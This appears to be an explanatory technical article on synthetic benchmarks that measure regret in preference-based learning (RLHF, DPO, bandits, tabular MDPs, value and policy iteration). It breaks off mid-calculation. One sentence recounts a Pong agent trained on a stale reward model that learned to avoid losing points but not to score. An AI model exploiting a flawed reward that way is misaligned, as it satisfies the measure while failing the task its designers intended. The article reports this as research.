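# Synthetic benchmarks for preference-based learning: measuring regret exactly with a known reward function

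## Preference learning, true rewards and regret

Preference-based learning is a family of machine-learning methods that train systems from comparisons between behaviours instead of numerical scores. A person, or a program standing in for one, looks at two behaviours, such as clips of a simulated robot or answers from a chatbot, and records which is better. This record is called a preference label. An algorithm then uses many labels to find behaviour that the comparisons favour. Engineers use comparisons because scoring rules are hard to write. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. Most people can recognise the result they want, but it is unclear how to express it as a function of the robot's sensor readings. They also found that people compare clips more consistently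 than they score them.

Most of these methods assume that the labels reflect a reward function, a rule that gives each behaviour a number, higher for better. With human labels, nobody can observe that function, so nobody can measure how far the trained system falls short of the best possible one. In a synthetic benchmark, the designer chooses a reward function, called the true reward function, and generates the labels from it. The designer hides this function from the learning algorithm and afterwards uses it to compute the shortfall, called the regret.

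### Policies, bandits and Markov decision processes

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, usually with some randomness. A language model is a policy because it assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt.

The simplest problem a policy can face is a bandit, in which it makes one choice from a fixed set of options, each with its own reward. Picking a single headline to show to every reader is a bandit problem. In a contextual bandit, the best option depends on information that arrives before the choice. *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (Roy, Ren and Yu, 2026) studies a router that receives a prompt and sends it to one of several language models. The best model for a coding question may be a poor one for a poem. Training a language model is also a contextual bandit problem if a whole response counts as one action.

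A Markov decision process is a sequence of choices in which each action changes the situation that follows. A walking robot is the usual example, because the torque it applies now determines its posture a moment later. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, define the process by its states, its actions, the probabilities of moving between states, a reward $R(s,a)$ for each action in each state, a distribution over starting states and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. The return of a run of $H$ steps is the discounted sum of its rewards,

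$$R(\tau) = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h R(s_h, a_h),$$

and the expected return $J(\pi)$ is the average of this sum over everything random in the environment and in the policy $\pi$. A bandit is the special case with one state and one step, where $J(\pi)$ is just the average reward of the options the policy picks. Take three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards 3, 1 and 0. A policy that always picks A has $J = 3$, and one that picks at random has $J = 4/3$.

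### From rewards to preference labels

Some rule has to connect rewards to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. For a prompt $x$ and two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ with true reward $r^*$, the probability that the labeller prefers $y_1$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

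The logistic function $\sigma$ maps a reward difference of zero to a probability of 0.5 and a large positive difference to a probability near 1. In the three-response example, the labeller prefers A to B with probability 0.88 and B to C with probability 0.73. For clips of a robot, Christiano and colleagues replace the single reward with the sum of the rewards over each clip.

The formula depends only on differences between rewards. If the designer adds 100 to the reward of every response to a prompt, the label probabilities don't change, so the absolute level of the reward can't be recovered from any number of labels. The scale of the reward does affect the probabilities. In the example, doubling every reward raises the probability of choosing A over B from 0.88 to 0.98.

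### Two routes from labels to a policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) goes through an explicit estimate of the reward. The algorithm fits a reward model $r_\phi$, typically a neural network, by choosing the parameters under which the observed labels are most probable. With $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the other, this means minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l))$. A second stage then searches for a policy that earns a high estimated reward without straying far from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which for a language model is normally the version that existed before preference training:

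$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the average, over the new policy's own responses, of the logarithm of the ratio of the new policy's probability to the reference policy's. It is zero when the two policies agree, and $\beta$ sets its weight. The penalty is there because a reward model is reliable only near the behaviour it was fitted to. Christiano and colleagues, who trained robots and game players without a reference policy, saw this problem when they fitted the reward model only to comparisons from the start of training. Their agent for the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. Their remedy was to keep collecting labels as the policy changed.

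Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the fact that the penalised objective has a known solution for any reward $r$:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where the sign $\propto$ means that the right-hand side still has to be rescaled, prompt by prompt, so that the probabilities add up to one. Turning the formula round expresses the reward through the policy, as $\beta \log\big(\pi_r(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That extra term cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, which needs only differences. The algorithm can therefore adjust the policy directly until it makes the labels probable, by minimising the average of

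$$-\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big),$$

where $s(y)$ is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the policy's probability for response $y$ divided by the reference policy's. This is the loss for fitting a reward model, with $s$ in the place of the estimated reward.

The remaining problem is ordinary classification, without reinforcement learning. Both methods have the same penalised optimum, but they may produce different policies when data is finite and training is imperfect.

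### Plain regret

Plain regret is the best achievable expected true reward minus the expected true reward of the learned policy. In symbols, for a learned policy $\hat\pi$ and a set $\Pi$ of policies that the learner could have produced,

$$\mathrm{Regret}(\hat\pi) = \max_{\pi \in \Pi} J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi),$$

with $J$ computed from the true reward function. In the example, always picking A has regret 0, always picking B has regret 2, and picking at random has regret 5/3. The unknown constant that the labels cannot reveal does no harm here, because it appears in both terms and drops out. The choice of $\Pi$ does matter. If a router can look only at the length of a prompt, zero regret means that it routes as well as length allows, which may be badly.

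Theorists state their guarantees in terms of regret. Roy and colleagues prove that the expected regret of their method shrinks in proportion to $T^{-1/2}$, where $T$ is the number of comparisons, and that no method can improve on that rate in the worst case. Halving the regret therefore takes about four times as many comparisons. For methods that train with the KL penalty, researchers often use regularised regret, which is the same shortfall measured on the penalised objective.

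### Why human labels cannot yield it

Rafailov and colleagues write that we "do not have access to" the reward behind human choices. Without that reward, nobody can evaluate $J$ for any policy, let alone find the policy that maximises it. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) give this as a reason for generating labels with a program in *B-Pref*, their benchmark for preference-based learning in simulated control tasks.

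People's preferences may not correspond to any reward function. They can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce that cycle. Roy and colleagues handle such cases by taking the scores whose Bradley–Terry probabilities are closest to the real preference probabilities, and they define regret on those scores. This definition is workable, but it measures regret against the optimum for an approximation of the labeller's preferences.

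Researchers with human data therefore report other quantities, commonly the reward model's accuracy, which is the share of held-out pairs it orders as the labeller did. Accuracy counts all pairs equally, while regret depends on which responses the policy picks. Suppose one reward model for the three responses swaps A and B, and another swaps B and C. Both order two of the three pairs correctly, but a policy that maximises the first will pick B and have regret 2, while a policy that maximises the second will pick A and have regret 0.

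Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, looked for the same effect in language models. They trained ten reward models on one dataset, flipping a different share of the labels for each, then treated each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect estimates of it. The rank correlation between an estimate's accuracy and the performance of the policy it produced was 0.75 when the policy picked the highest-scoring of several sampled responses, and 0.61 when the policy was trained with PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak, which seems harsh for a correlation of 0.75, but reward models of similar accuracy did lead to policies of quite different quality. The figures are also rough, because the ninety pairings come from only ten models. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites this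 study and two others in which more accurate reward models did not reliably give stronger language models.

Win rate is the other common substitute. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) uses it in one experiment, on a public dataset of human preferences about chatbot answers. GPT-4.1 compares each of the trained model's responses with the one the human labeller chose, and the win rate is the share of comparisons that the trained model wins. It measures how often the model beats one opponent, but not by how much. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response with reward 6 beats one with reward 0 in 99.8% of comparisons, and a response with reward 10 wins almost always. Their regret differs by four units, but their win rates differ by only about a quarter of a percentage point. A win rate of, say, 70% also does not show how high a better policy could have scored.

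### The synthetic procedure

A synthetic benchmark supplies the missing quantities by construction, in five steps:

1. Fix an environment and a true reward function, and a reference policy if the method needs one.
2. Compute the policy that is optimal for that reward, and its value.
3. Select pairs of behaviours and label them from the true reward function, for instance by sampling from the Bradley–Terry model.
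4. Give the learner the labelled pairs, but not the reward function, and let it train a policy.
5. Score the trained policy with the true reward function and subtract the result from the optimal value.

Han and colleagues followed this procedure to find out which pairs of responses are worth labelling. In their simplest setting, a policy is a probability distribution over a list of items representing responses. They drew an uneven reference policy, like a language model's, and true rewards that were close together, so each label carried little information. They computed the optimum with the closed-form solution above. They then sampled noisy Bradley–Terry labels under several rules for choosing pairs, trained a policy with DPO for each rule, and computed its gap to the optimum on the penalised objective.

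Choosing pairs of items that the reference policy already favoured worked poorly, leaving a large gap that hardly narrowed as labels were added. Choosing pairs uniformly worked better, and a rule derived from their theory worked best. With real labellers, they could have ranked the rules by win rate but could not have measured how much of the possible improvement each one missed.

### What "exact" covers

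"Exact" describes the score of a given policy on a given instance. An instance is one draw of environment, true reward function and reference policy. When the prompts and responses form finite lists, $J$ is a finite sum over them, and subtraction gives the regret with no error beyond rounding. The evaluation uses no panel of judges, and repeating it on the same policy gives the same number.

The steps that lead to the score are still random. The labels are drawn from a probability model, so a second set of labels for the same pairs would differ. Training usually adds more randomness through the starting parameters and the order of the data. The instance is also one of many the designer might have drawn, and a method that does well on it may do worse on another.

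Han and colleagues address this by repeating the experiment. In a contextual version with 200 training prompts and 16 candidate responses for each, they generated five independent instances and ran 20 repetitions. Their rule reduced the average gap by 4–44% compared with one rival method, depending on the number of labels, and by 58–61% compared with another. Even if each gap is exact, these percentages are estimates, and five instances are not many to support the 4% end of the range.

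Measuring regret exactly also requires knowing the optimal policy, which is unavailable in larger experiments. When Han and colleagues moved on to a real language model writing film reviews, they still had a known reward, the output of a sentiment classifier, but no optimal policy for comparison. They could plot a policy's reward against its distance from the reference policy, but could not calculate its regret.

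The same limit applies to the earliest deep-learning work of this kind. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues tested their method on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games, all of which have a known task reward. Besides human labellers, they used a program that always preferred the clip with the higher task reward, and they measured every policy on that reward. Wilson and others had already drawn simulated labels from a statistical model in 2012. For comparison, Christiano and colleagues also trained policies directly on the task reward. With 700 labels, their method nearly matched these policies on all the robotics tasks, and with 1,400 it slightly outperformed them. The comparison policies were therefore not optimal, since no policy can beat an optimal one. The gap to them was not regret in the strict sense, which can be measured only in an environment that can be solved.

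## Choosing the environment and the true reward

The environment determines how much a designer can find out about the best policy. In a bandit with a few options, the designer can find the best one by comparing their known rewards. In a simulated robot task, nobody knows the best policy, so the designer can only train a strong agent and compare others with it. Other environments fall between these two. Some are small enough for a computer to solve, and researchers build others around a solution they chose beforehand.

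### Bandits with a few arms

In the smallest benchmarks, the true reward function is a short list of numbers. An example in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) has three actions, with rewards 1, 0 and 0. The experiments in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) use ten actions, first with one prompt and then with five. The optimum can be computed exactly for both kinds of regret. The best plain policy chooses the action with the largest reward, and the closed-form solution gives the best penalised policy.

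A failure in a setting as simple as a bandit has few possible causes. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) describes a bandit with 1,000 arms, where the reference policy rarely picks the best arm. In each of 5,000 rounds, the policy made 64 choices, which formed 32 training pairs. The policy trained with DPO settled on an inferior arm because it never tried the best one. Three variants of a method that rewards exploration found the best arm. The experimenters designed the bandit to need exploration, so the result shows that DPO can fail this way but not how often it does.

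The arms can also stand for physical settings. Tucker, Li and colleagues (2022) present *POLAR*, a toolbox for tuning robot behaviour, such as walking gait, by preference. To test it without people, they used the Hartmann function, a standard test problem for optimisation methods, as the true reward. The toolbox restricts each parameter to a grid of values, which makes the problem a bandit with many arms, where neighbouring arms have similar rewards. In the six-parameter version, they measured regret as the true reward of the best setting minus that of the setting the learner rated highest.

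### Linear contextual bandits

With many prompts, writing down a separate reward for every response soon becomes impractical. The common solution is a linear reward,

$$r^*(x,y) = \theta^\top \phi(x,y),$$

where the features $\phi(x,y)$ are $d$ numbers describing the prompt and the response, and the weights $\theta$ set how much each feature counts. The learner sees the features but not the weights. If each prompt has a finite list of candidate responses, the optimum is still exact, because a program can compute the reward of every candidate. The same weights apply to all prompts, so the designer can also test a policy on prompts that were absent from training.

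The choice of features determines whether the best response can depend on the prompt. Han and colleagues combined four prompt features, four response features and the four products of the two. The prompt features are identical for all responses to a prompt, so their weights cancel out and don't affect any label or choice. The response features make some responses better for all prompts. Only the products allow the best response to change with the prompt.

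A benchmark can accidentally make the best action depend too little on the prompt. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025), the prompt $x$ and the action $a$ are lists of five numbers, and the reward is $x^\top W a$ for a five-by-five matrix $W$. All the entries come from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. Since none is negative, an action with large entries tends to earn a high reward for every prompt, so a policy that ignores the prompt may have little regret. Entries centred on zero would avoid the problem. A designer can check for it by computing the regret of the best policy that ignores the prompt.

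At the other extreme, one-hot features give each prompt–response pair its own feature, equal to 1 for that pair and 0 for all others, so the feature's weight is the pair's reward. A linear model with these features can represent any table of rewards, which guarantees realizability (the assumption that the learner's model class contains the true reward function). But labels for one prompt then carry no information about another.

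### Small decision processes

In a tabular decision process, the states and actions are few enough to store every transition probability and reward in a table. Dynamic programming then finds the optimal policy and its value. Unlike bandits, these environments include actions whose benefit comes later.

The classic example is RiverSwim, a chain of states in which a swimmer can drift back for a small reward or swim against the current towards a large one. A learner soon discovers the small reward and may never explore further. *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses a version with six states. The learner sees the states and a noisy label for which of two runs earned more, but not the rewards themselves, and the experimenters express its performance as a share of the optimal policy's reward. *Variance Driven Exploration* (2026) makes the river's length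 adjustable, so experimenters can increase the difficulty one state at a time.

A combination lock is a harsher environment because only an unbroken series of correct actions reaches the reward. The version in *Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes* (2026) has ten states and three actions, and even a correct action sends the agent back to the start 1% of the time. A policy that acts at random makes the nine correct choices in a row about once in 20,000 attempts. This is especially bad for preference learning because two runs that both miss the reward have the same return, so a Bradley–Terry label favors either one with equal probability. A dataset of random runs would therefore contain almost no information about the reward.

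Testing on random processes helps avoid conclusions that hold only for one hand-made chain. The 2019 experiments used random processes with ten states and five actions. The transition probabilities came from a Dirichlet distribution with all parameters at 0.1, which concentrates the probability on a few next states. The rewards came from an exponential distribution, so most were small and a few were large, and were then shifted and rescaled to a minimum of 0 and a mean of 1. Such a process is less likely than RiverSwim to have its best reward at the end of a long route, so the two kinds of test complement each other.

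Random instances also affect how confidence intervals should be computed. *OPSRL-SSP* (2026), which concerns learning from numerical costs, uses 20 random processes and runs each method 20 times on each. It averages the runs within each process, then computes the confidence interval from the 20 averages. An interval from 400 runs on a single process would be narrower but would describe only that process.

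### Control with a built-in optimum

A robot's joint angles vary continuously, so no table can hold all its states. One way around this is to choose a policy first and then construct a reward that makes it optimal.

*Semi-pessimistic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a small example in which the state is a pair of numbers, the action $a$ is −1, 0 or 1, and the average reward is $5a(s_1+s_2)$. The best immediate choice is 1 when $s_1+s_2$ is positive and −1 when it is negative. It is also best in the long run, because swapping 1 for −1 only mirrors the next state about the origin, and mirrored states have the same value. Choosing 0 gives an average reward of zero and leads to states near the origin, where rewards are small. The optimal policy is therefore known exactly, though the experimenters estimate its value by simulation.

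Pleiss, Schmidt and Schiffer (2026), in *Synthetic Monitoring Environments for Reinforcement Learning*, turn this idea into a generator of tasks. States and actions are lists of $N_s$ and $N_a$ numbers between 0 and 1, and the next state is

$$s_{t+1} = \psi(s_t + a_t W + b).$$

The matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ are random but fixed for each task. The function $\psi$ is a triangle wave, which folds any number back into the range from 0 to 1. If the states are uniformly distributed before a given action, $\psi$ keeps them uniformly distributed after it. Without this property, the states might collect in a small region, and an agent could score well by learning the right actions only there.

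The optimal policy is a random neural network. Each layer centres its inputs on zero, multiplies them by a matrix with orthogonal rows, and passes the results through the cumulative normal distribution function. Pleiss and colleagues scale the weights so that the outputs spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1. With one layer, the optimal action is a nearly linear function of the state. Adding layers makes the relationship more nonlinear.

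The reward measures how closely the agent's action $a_t$ matches the optimal action $a_t^*$:

$$\tilde r_t = 1 - \frac{1}{N_a}\sum_{i}|a_{t,i}-a^*_{t,i}|, \qquad r_t = \max\big(0,\; 4(\tilde r_t - 0.75)\big).$$

A perfect match earns 1, the maximum reward for any step. The built-in policy earns 1 in every state, so we know it is optimal without having to search. The instantaneous regret at step $t$ is therefore $1 - r_t$, and the regret over $T$ steps is $T$ minus the agent's total reward.

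The formula subtracts 0.75 because an agent that always chooses the middle of the range has an average similarity of 0.75. This policy still earns a small positive return, although Pleiss and colleagues put it at zero, because the maximum in the formula discards the below-average steps and keeps the others. With four action dimensions and evenly spread optimal actions, the policy would collect about 0.12 per step, and a normalised return should use that figure as its baseline.

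An experimenter can vary six properties independently: the number of state dimensions, the number of action dimensions, the depth of the optimal policy, the interval between rewards, a minimum reward below which a step gets nothing, and a survival threshold that ends the run after a poor step. Pleiss and colleagues varied these properties for three common algorithms, with ten random seeds each and runs of 100 steps. PPO, which learns only from its latest runs, handled long intervals between rewards best, but its performance dropped most when the minimum reward was high. TD3 and SAC also reuse older experience. TD3 did very well on simple tasks, but its performance fell fastest as dimensions were added. SAC was the most robust to large state and action spaces.

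Pleiss and colleagues also tested the trained agents on states outside the training range. Similarity to the optimal action fell by 1.4% on average just outside the range and by 5.1% in the most distant region. They present all these results as a check that the environments behave sensibly rather than as discoveries. That seems right, since they ran each algorithm with its standard settings, and tuning might change the ranking.

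These tasks require less planning than one might expect from their changing states. Because a perfect match is available in every state, an agent never has to give up reward now for more later. When rewards arrive at every step, a learner that ignores the future can still be optimal. Delaying rewards makes it harder to work out which action earned them, but doesn't change the best action. In this respect the tasks are closer to a contextual bandit than to RiverSwim. Pleiss and colleagues also acknowledge that the generator leaves out discontinuous dynamics and severe bottlenecks.

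The agents in these tests received numerical rewards. For a preference benchmark, the designer would have to hide the rewards, cut the runs into segments and label pairs of segments by their total reward. The designer would also have to remove from the standard observation the reward accumulated since the agent last received any. The survival threshold should be zero, because otherwise the length of a run reveals something about its reward.

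The cut-off at 0.75 also makes some labels random, because two poor segments may both earn nothing even if one is clearly better. Using $\tilde r_t$ as the true reward, for both labelling and scoring, would solve this without changing the optimal policy. A KL penalty would change the optimal policy, because the best penalised policy is a compromise between maximising reward and staying close to the reference policy. The built-in solution therefore gives plain regret but not regularised regret.

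### Standard control tasks

Standard tasks have more realistic dynamics, but they were not designed to have a known solution. In *CRED*, Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026) use Lunar Lander, in which a craft must land on a pad. They gave each of ten simulated users different true weights for vertical speed and horizontal position, and trained PPO agents to produce the landings for comparison. A trained agent may perform well, but there is no proof that it is optimal.

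Tung and colleagues avoid the problem by reporting the correlation between true and estimated rewards, which reached 0.998 for the lander. Like a reward model's accuracy, this correlation does not show how well a policy trained on the estimated reward would land. They could have reported regret for another of their tasks, in which a robot delivers food over a street network, because dynamic programming finds the best route.

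When only a trained agent is available for reference, a learner's gap to that agent is a lower bound on its regret, because the unknown optimum is at least as good as the agent. The gap can be negative, as it was when Christiano and colleagues' method outperformed agents trained on the true reward. Two learners can still be compared, because the difference between their true returns equals the difference between their regrets, whatever the optimum is. A designer also has to check that the reward makes a difference on the chosen task, because on some tasks it makes very little.

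### Drawing the reward and setting the difficulty

Researchers usually draw linear weights by taking $d$ independent numbers from a normal distribution. Dividing the vector by its length gives a uniformly random point on the unit sphere. For their ten users, Tung and colleagues drew 1,000 random weight vectors, clustered them and used the cluster centres, which gave a more varied set than ten independent draws might have.

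Dividing the weight vector by its length has a large effect on the labels. If the weights and each response's random feature vector both have length 1, the typical reward difference between two responses is $\sqrt{2/d}$ in $d$ dimensions. This is 0.63 in 5 dimensions, where a Bradley–Terry labeller prefers the better response with probability 0.65, and 0.14 in 100 dimensions, where the probability is 0.54. If the weights are normal and not divided by their length, the typical difference is 1.4 in any dimension. If the features are also left undivided, it is 14 in 100 dimensions, and the labels are almost never wrong. A designer who raises the dimension to make a problem harder may therefore unintentionally make the labels much noisier or much cleaner. The designer can avoid this by rescaling the rewards after drawing them so that the typical difference has a chosen value, and reporting that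 value.

Higher dimension also makes learning harder by limiting how well the pairs can cover every direction. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) considers features of length 1 and pairs drawn independently from the reference policy. The squared feature differences, summed over all $d$ directions, then average at most 2, so in the least-covered direction they average at most $2/d$. The paper's bound on the error of the estimated reward is at least proportional to $d/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of pairs. Doubling the dimension therefore requires at least four times as many pairs for the same guarantee, although the actual error may grow more slowly.

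A wide range of rewards makes the labels more reliable, but they give less information about the size of reward differences because the Bradley–Terry probability hardly changes once it is close to 1. For this reason, the analysis in *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling* (2025) includes a constant that can grow exponentially with the size of the features and weights. The lost information matters most for regularised regret, because the penalised optimum depends on how far apart the rewards are. For plain regret, the learner only needs to find the best response, and reliable labels make that easier.

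The gap between the best and second-best action determines how many comparisons it takes to tell them apart. With a gap of 1, about 15 comparisons put the better action's share of wins two standard errors above one half. With a gap of 0.1, it takes about 1,600. *A Refined Analysis of UCBVI* (2025) makes its five-state RiverSwim difficult in this way. The gap in the starting state is about 0.1, while the total reward over a run is on the order of 10.

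A small reward gap makes the best action hard to identify, but a mistake adds little regret. Suppose a learner sees 100 comparisons of two actions and picks the one that won more often. Its expected regret is about 0.009 with a gap of 0.02, 0.034 with a gap of 0.15, and practically zero with a gap of 1. Expected regret is largest at an intermediate gap, which shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. A benchmark with a single gap can therefore make a method look good or bad depending on the amount of data.

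Adding actions also narrows the gap between the top two rewards. When rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, the gap averages 0.54 with 10 actions and 0.36 with 100. To study one factor at a time, a designer can draw the rewards and then adjust the best one to get the intended gap.

Random neural networks provide rewards that no linear model can represent exactly. If the prompts and responses form finite lists, the optimum can still be computed exactly by evaluating the network on every pair. A badly scaled network may give nearly the same reward to every pair, so the scaling needs attention. The monitoring environments, for example, define their reward through a random network. For free-form text, researchers usually treat a large trained reward model as the true reward instead.

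### The reference policy and the compared behaviours

The simplest reference policy is uniform, giving every response the same probability. The three-action and ten-action bandits described above use one, as does the synthetic test in *LatentCP-DPO* (2026). This case is easy because the reference policy does not affect the ranking of responses, so the penalised optimum always gives the highest probability to the response with the highest reward. Pairs drawn from the reference policy also include all responses equally often.

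For the earlier responses A, B and C, with rewards 3, 1 and 0, a uniform reference policy and $\beta = 1$ give a penalised optimum that picks A 84% of the time, and 44% of the pairs drawn from the reference policy compare A with another response. If the reference policy instead picks A with probability 0.01, B with 0.49 and C with 0.50, the optimum picks A only 10% of the time and B 66% of the time. Just 2% of the pairs then compare A with another response, so the learner has far less evidence about A. The policy with the lowest regularised regret now mostly picks B, although always picking A still gives the lowest plain regret. With $\beta = 0.1$ the optimum again picks A almost always, but the share of pairs that compare A with another response is still 2%.

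Language models assign very uneven probabilities to responses, so a benchmark meant to inform their training should include a skewed reference policy. For their contextual experiment, Han and colleagues drew one from the same linear family as the learner's policies and made its weights large, which concentrates the probability on a few responses. The designer also has to decide whether the reference policy favours good responses, as a competent model would, favours bad ones, or is unrelated to the reward. The policy should give every candidate some probability, because the KL penalty rules out any response whose reference probability is zero.

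The pairs for labelling don't have to come from the reference policy. In *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins*, choosing the pairs with the most potential to improve the policy reached a given error in about a sixth as many iterations as choosing pairs uniformly. *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) proves a similar advantage for its mixed samplers. With exact gradients, they roughly square DPO's error at each step, while uniform sampling reduces it by a constant factor. With noisy gradients, the mixed samplers also reduce the error only by a constant factor, and only down to the noise level. Two learning methods should therefore be compared on the same pairs, unless choosing pairs is part of the method.

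For control tasks, the designer needs runs of varying quality. Pleiss and colleagues produced them by mixing the optimal action with the action of a second random network, in a proportion redrawn at each step. In their noisiest data for a one-layer optimal policy, the average similarity to the optimal action was 0.84. An algorithm that imitated the data also reached 0.84, and one that also used the rewards reached 0.91. With a 50-layer optimal policy, agents reached only 0.80 even when the data had no random actions mixed in, while always choosing the middle action scored 0.75. A task this hard can't separate good methods from bad ones, at least with the 50,000 steps of data used there.

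The table lists the environments from the least to the most realistic.

| Environment | How the designer obtains the optimum | What it can test | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit with a few arms | Exactly, from the list of rewards or the closed-form solution | Label noise, gaps, choice of pairs, skewed reference policies | New prompts, delayed consequences |
| Linear contextual bandit | Exactly, by computing the reward of every candidate | Generalisation to new prompts, effects of dimension and coverage | Delayed consequences; non-linear rewards, unless the designer adds them |
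| Small tabular decision process | Exactly up to numerical precision, by dynamic programming | Exploration, planning, credit for delayed rewards | Large or continuous state spaces |
| Continuous control with a built-in optimum | Exactly for plain regret, by construction; simulation may still be necessary to estimate values | Effects of state and action dimensions, complex optimal policies, unfamiliar states | Trade-offs between present and future reward, irregular dynamics, regularised regret |
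| Standard control task | Not at all; a trained agent gives only a lower bound on regret | Performance with realistic dynamics, ranking of methods by true return | The size of the remaining shortfall |

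## Computing the optimum and the regret

In a tabular decision process, plain regret is the value of the best policy minus the value of the learned one. A policy's value $J(\pi)$ is the average of $V^\pi(s)$ over the starting states, where $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected discounted reward from state $s$ onwards under policy $\pi$. Because the designer knows every transition probability and every reward, a program can compute both policies' values without running them.

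A process with two states is enough to show each step of the calculation. In state A, the action "stay" gives a reward of 1 and keeps the agent in A, while "go" gives a reward of 0 and moves it to B. In state B, the agent has no choice of action and receives a reward of 2 at every step forever. The discount factor is 0.9, and every run starts in A.

### The value of the best policy

The optimal values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation,

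$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \Big].$$

State B is worth $2/(1-0.9) = 20$, so going from A to B is worth $0.9 \times 20 = 18$. Staying for one step and then going is worth $1 + 0.9 \times 18 = 17.2$, so the best policy goes at once and $V^*(A) = 18$.

In a larger process the values depend on each other in loops, so we cannot read them off this way. Value iteration starts from a guess, usually zero for every state, and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the equation to all states. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, show that each such sweep over the states multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. Starting from zero, with rewards between 0 and 1, the error after $k$ sweeps is at most $\gamma^k/(1-\gamma)$. The rewards in the example go up to 2, which doubles the bound.

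The first three sweeps give A the values 1, 1.9 and 3.42. In the third sweep "go" already beats "stay", so the program has found the best action while its value for A is still far below 18. It takes 73 sweeps to bring both values within 0.01 of the truth. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996) note in *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey* that the greedy policy, which picks the action that looks best under the current values, is often optimal long before the values converge.

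The sweeps can stop once no value changes by more than $\epsilon$ in a sweep, because the greedy policy is then within $2\epsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ of the optimum in every state. In the example, this rule needs 79 sweeps to guarantee a loss below 0.01. *Geometric Re-Analysis of Classical MDP Solving Algorithms* (2025) analyses a sharper rule, which stops when the span of the changes (the largest minus the smallest) is at most $\epsilon(1-\gamma)/\gamma$. In the fourth sweep both states gain exactly 1.458, so the span is zero and the program can stop. Later sweeps would also add equal amounts to both states, which doesn't alter any comparison between actions.

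Policy iteration computes the exact values of a policy, switches to the greedy policy for those values, and repeats until nothing changes, so there is no need to decide when to stop. If the first policy is "always stay", the values of A and B are 10 and 20. Going from A is worth 18, so the policy switches to going there. The new values are 18 and 20, no other action does better, and the program stops. It always stops because there are finitely many deterministic policies and every round except the last improves the policy (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview*). This is the most convenient method for a benchmark because it ends with an optimal policy and its exact value. Linear programming also gives an exact answer, by finding the smallest values that no action can improve on.

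If every run lasts a fixed number of steps, the designer uses backward induction. The program sets the value after the last step to zero and works backwards, applying the Bellman equation once per step. Value iteration from zero performs the same calculation, so the sweeps above also give the optimal values of short runs. The best action depends on the time left, since in A the agent should stay with one or two steps left and go with three or more. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) allows for this by defining a policy as a separate rule for each step. A learner that ignores the time can't always match such a policy, so some of its regret may remain however much data it gets. To exclude that part, the designer has to restrict the comparison set $\Pi$ to policies that also ignore the time.

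### The value of the learned policy

For a fixed policy there is no maximum to take, and the equations become linear. Let $r_\pi$ be the list of average rewards that the policy earns in each state, and $P_\pi$ the matrix of probabilities with which it moves between states. Then

$$V^\pi = r_\pi + \gamma P_\pi V^\pi, \qquad\text{so}\qquad V^\pi = (I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} r_\pi .$$

The matrix $I - \gamma P_\pi$ is invertible when $\gamma < 1$. Each entry of $P_\pi v$ is a weighted average of the entries of $v$, so the largest absolute value in $P_\pi v$ is no greater than that in $v$. Multiplying by $\gamma$ makes it strictly smaller unless $v$ is zero. Only the zero vector can therefore satisfy $v = \gamma P_\pi v$, so $I - \gamma P_\pi$ sends no other vector to zero.

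Suppose the learned policy goes with probability one half at each step. Its average reward is 0.5 in A and 2 in B, and the system is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.55 & -0.45 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} V(A) \\ V(B) \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

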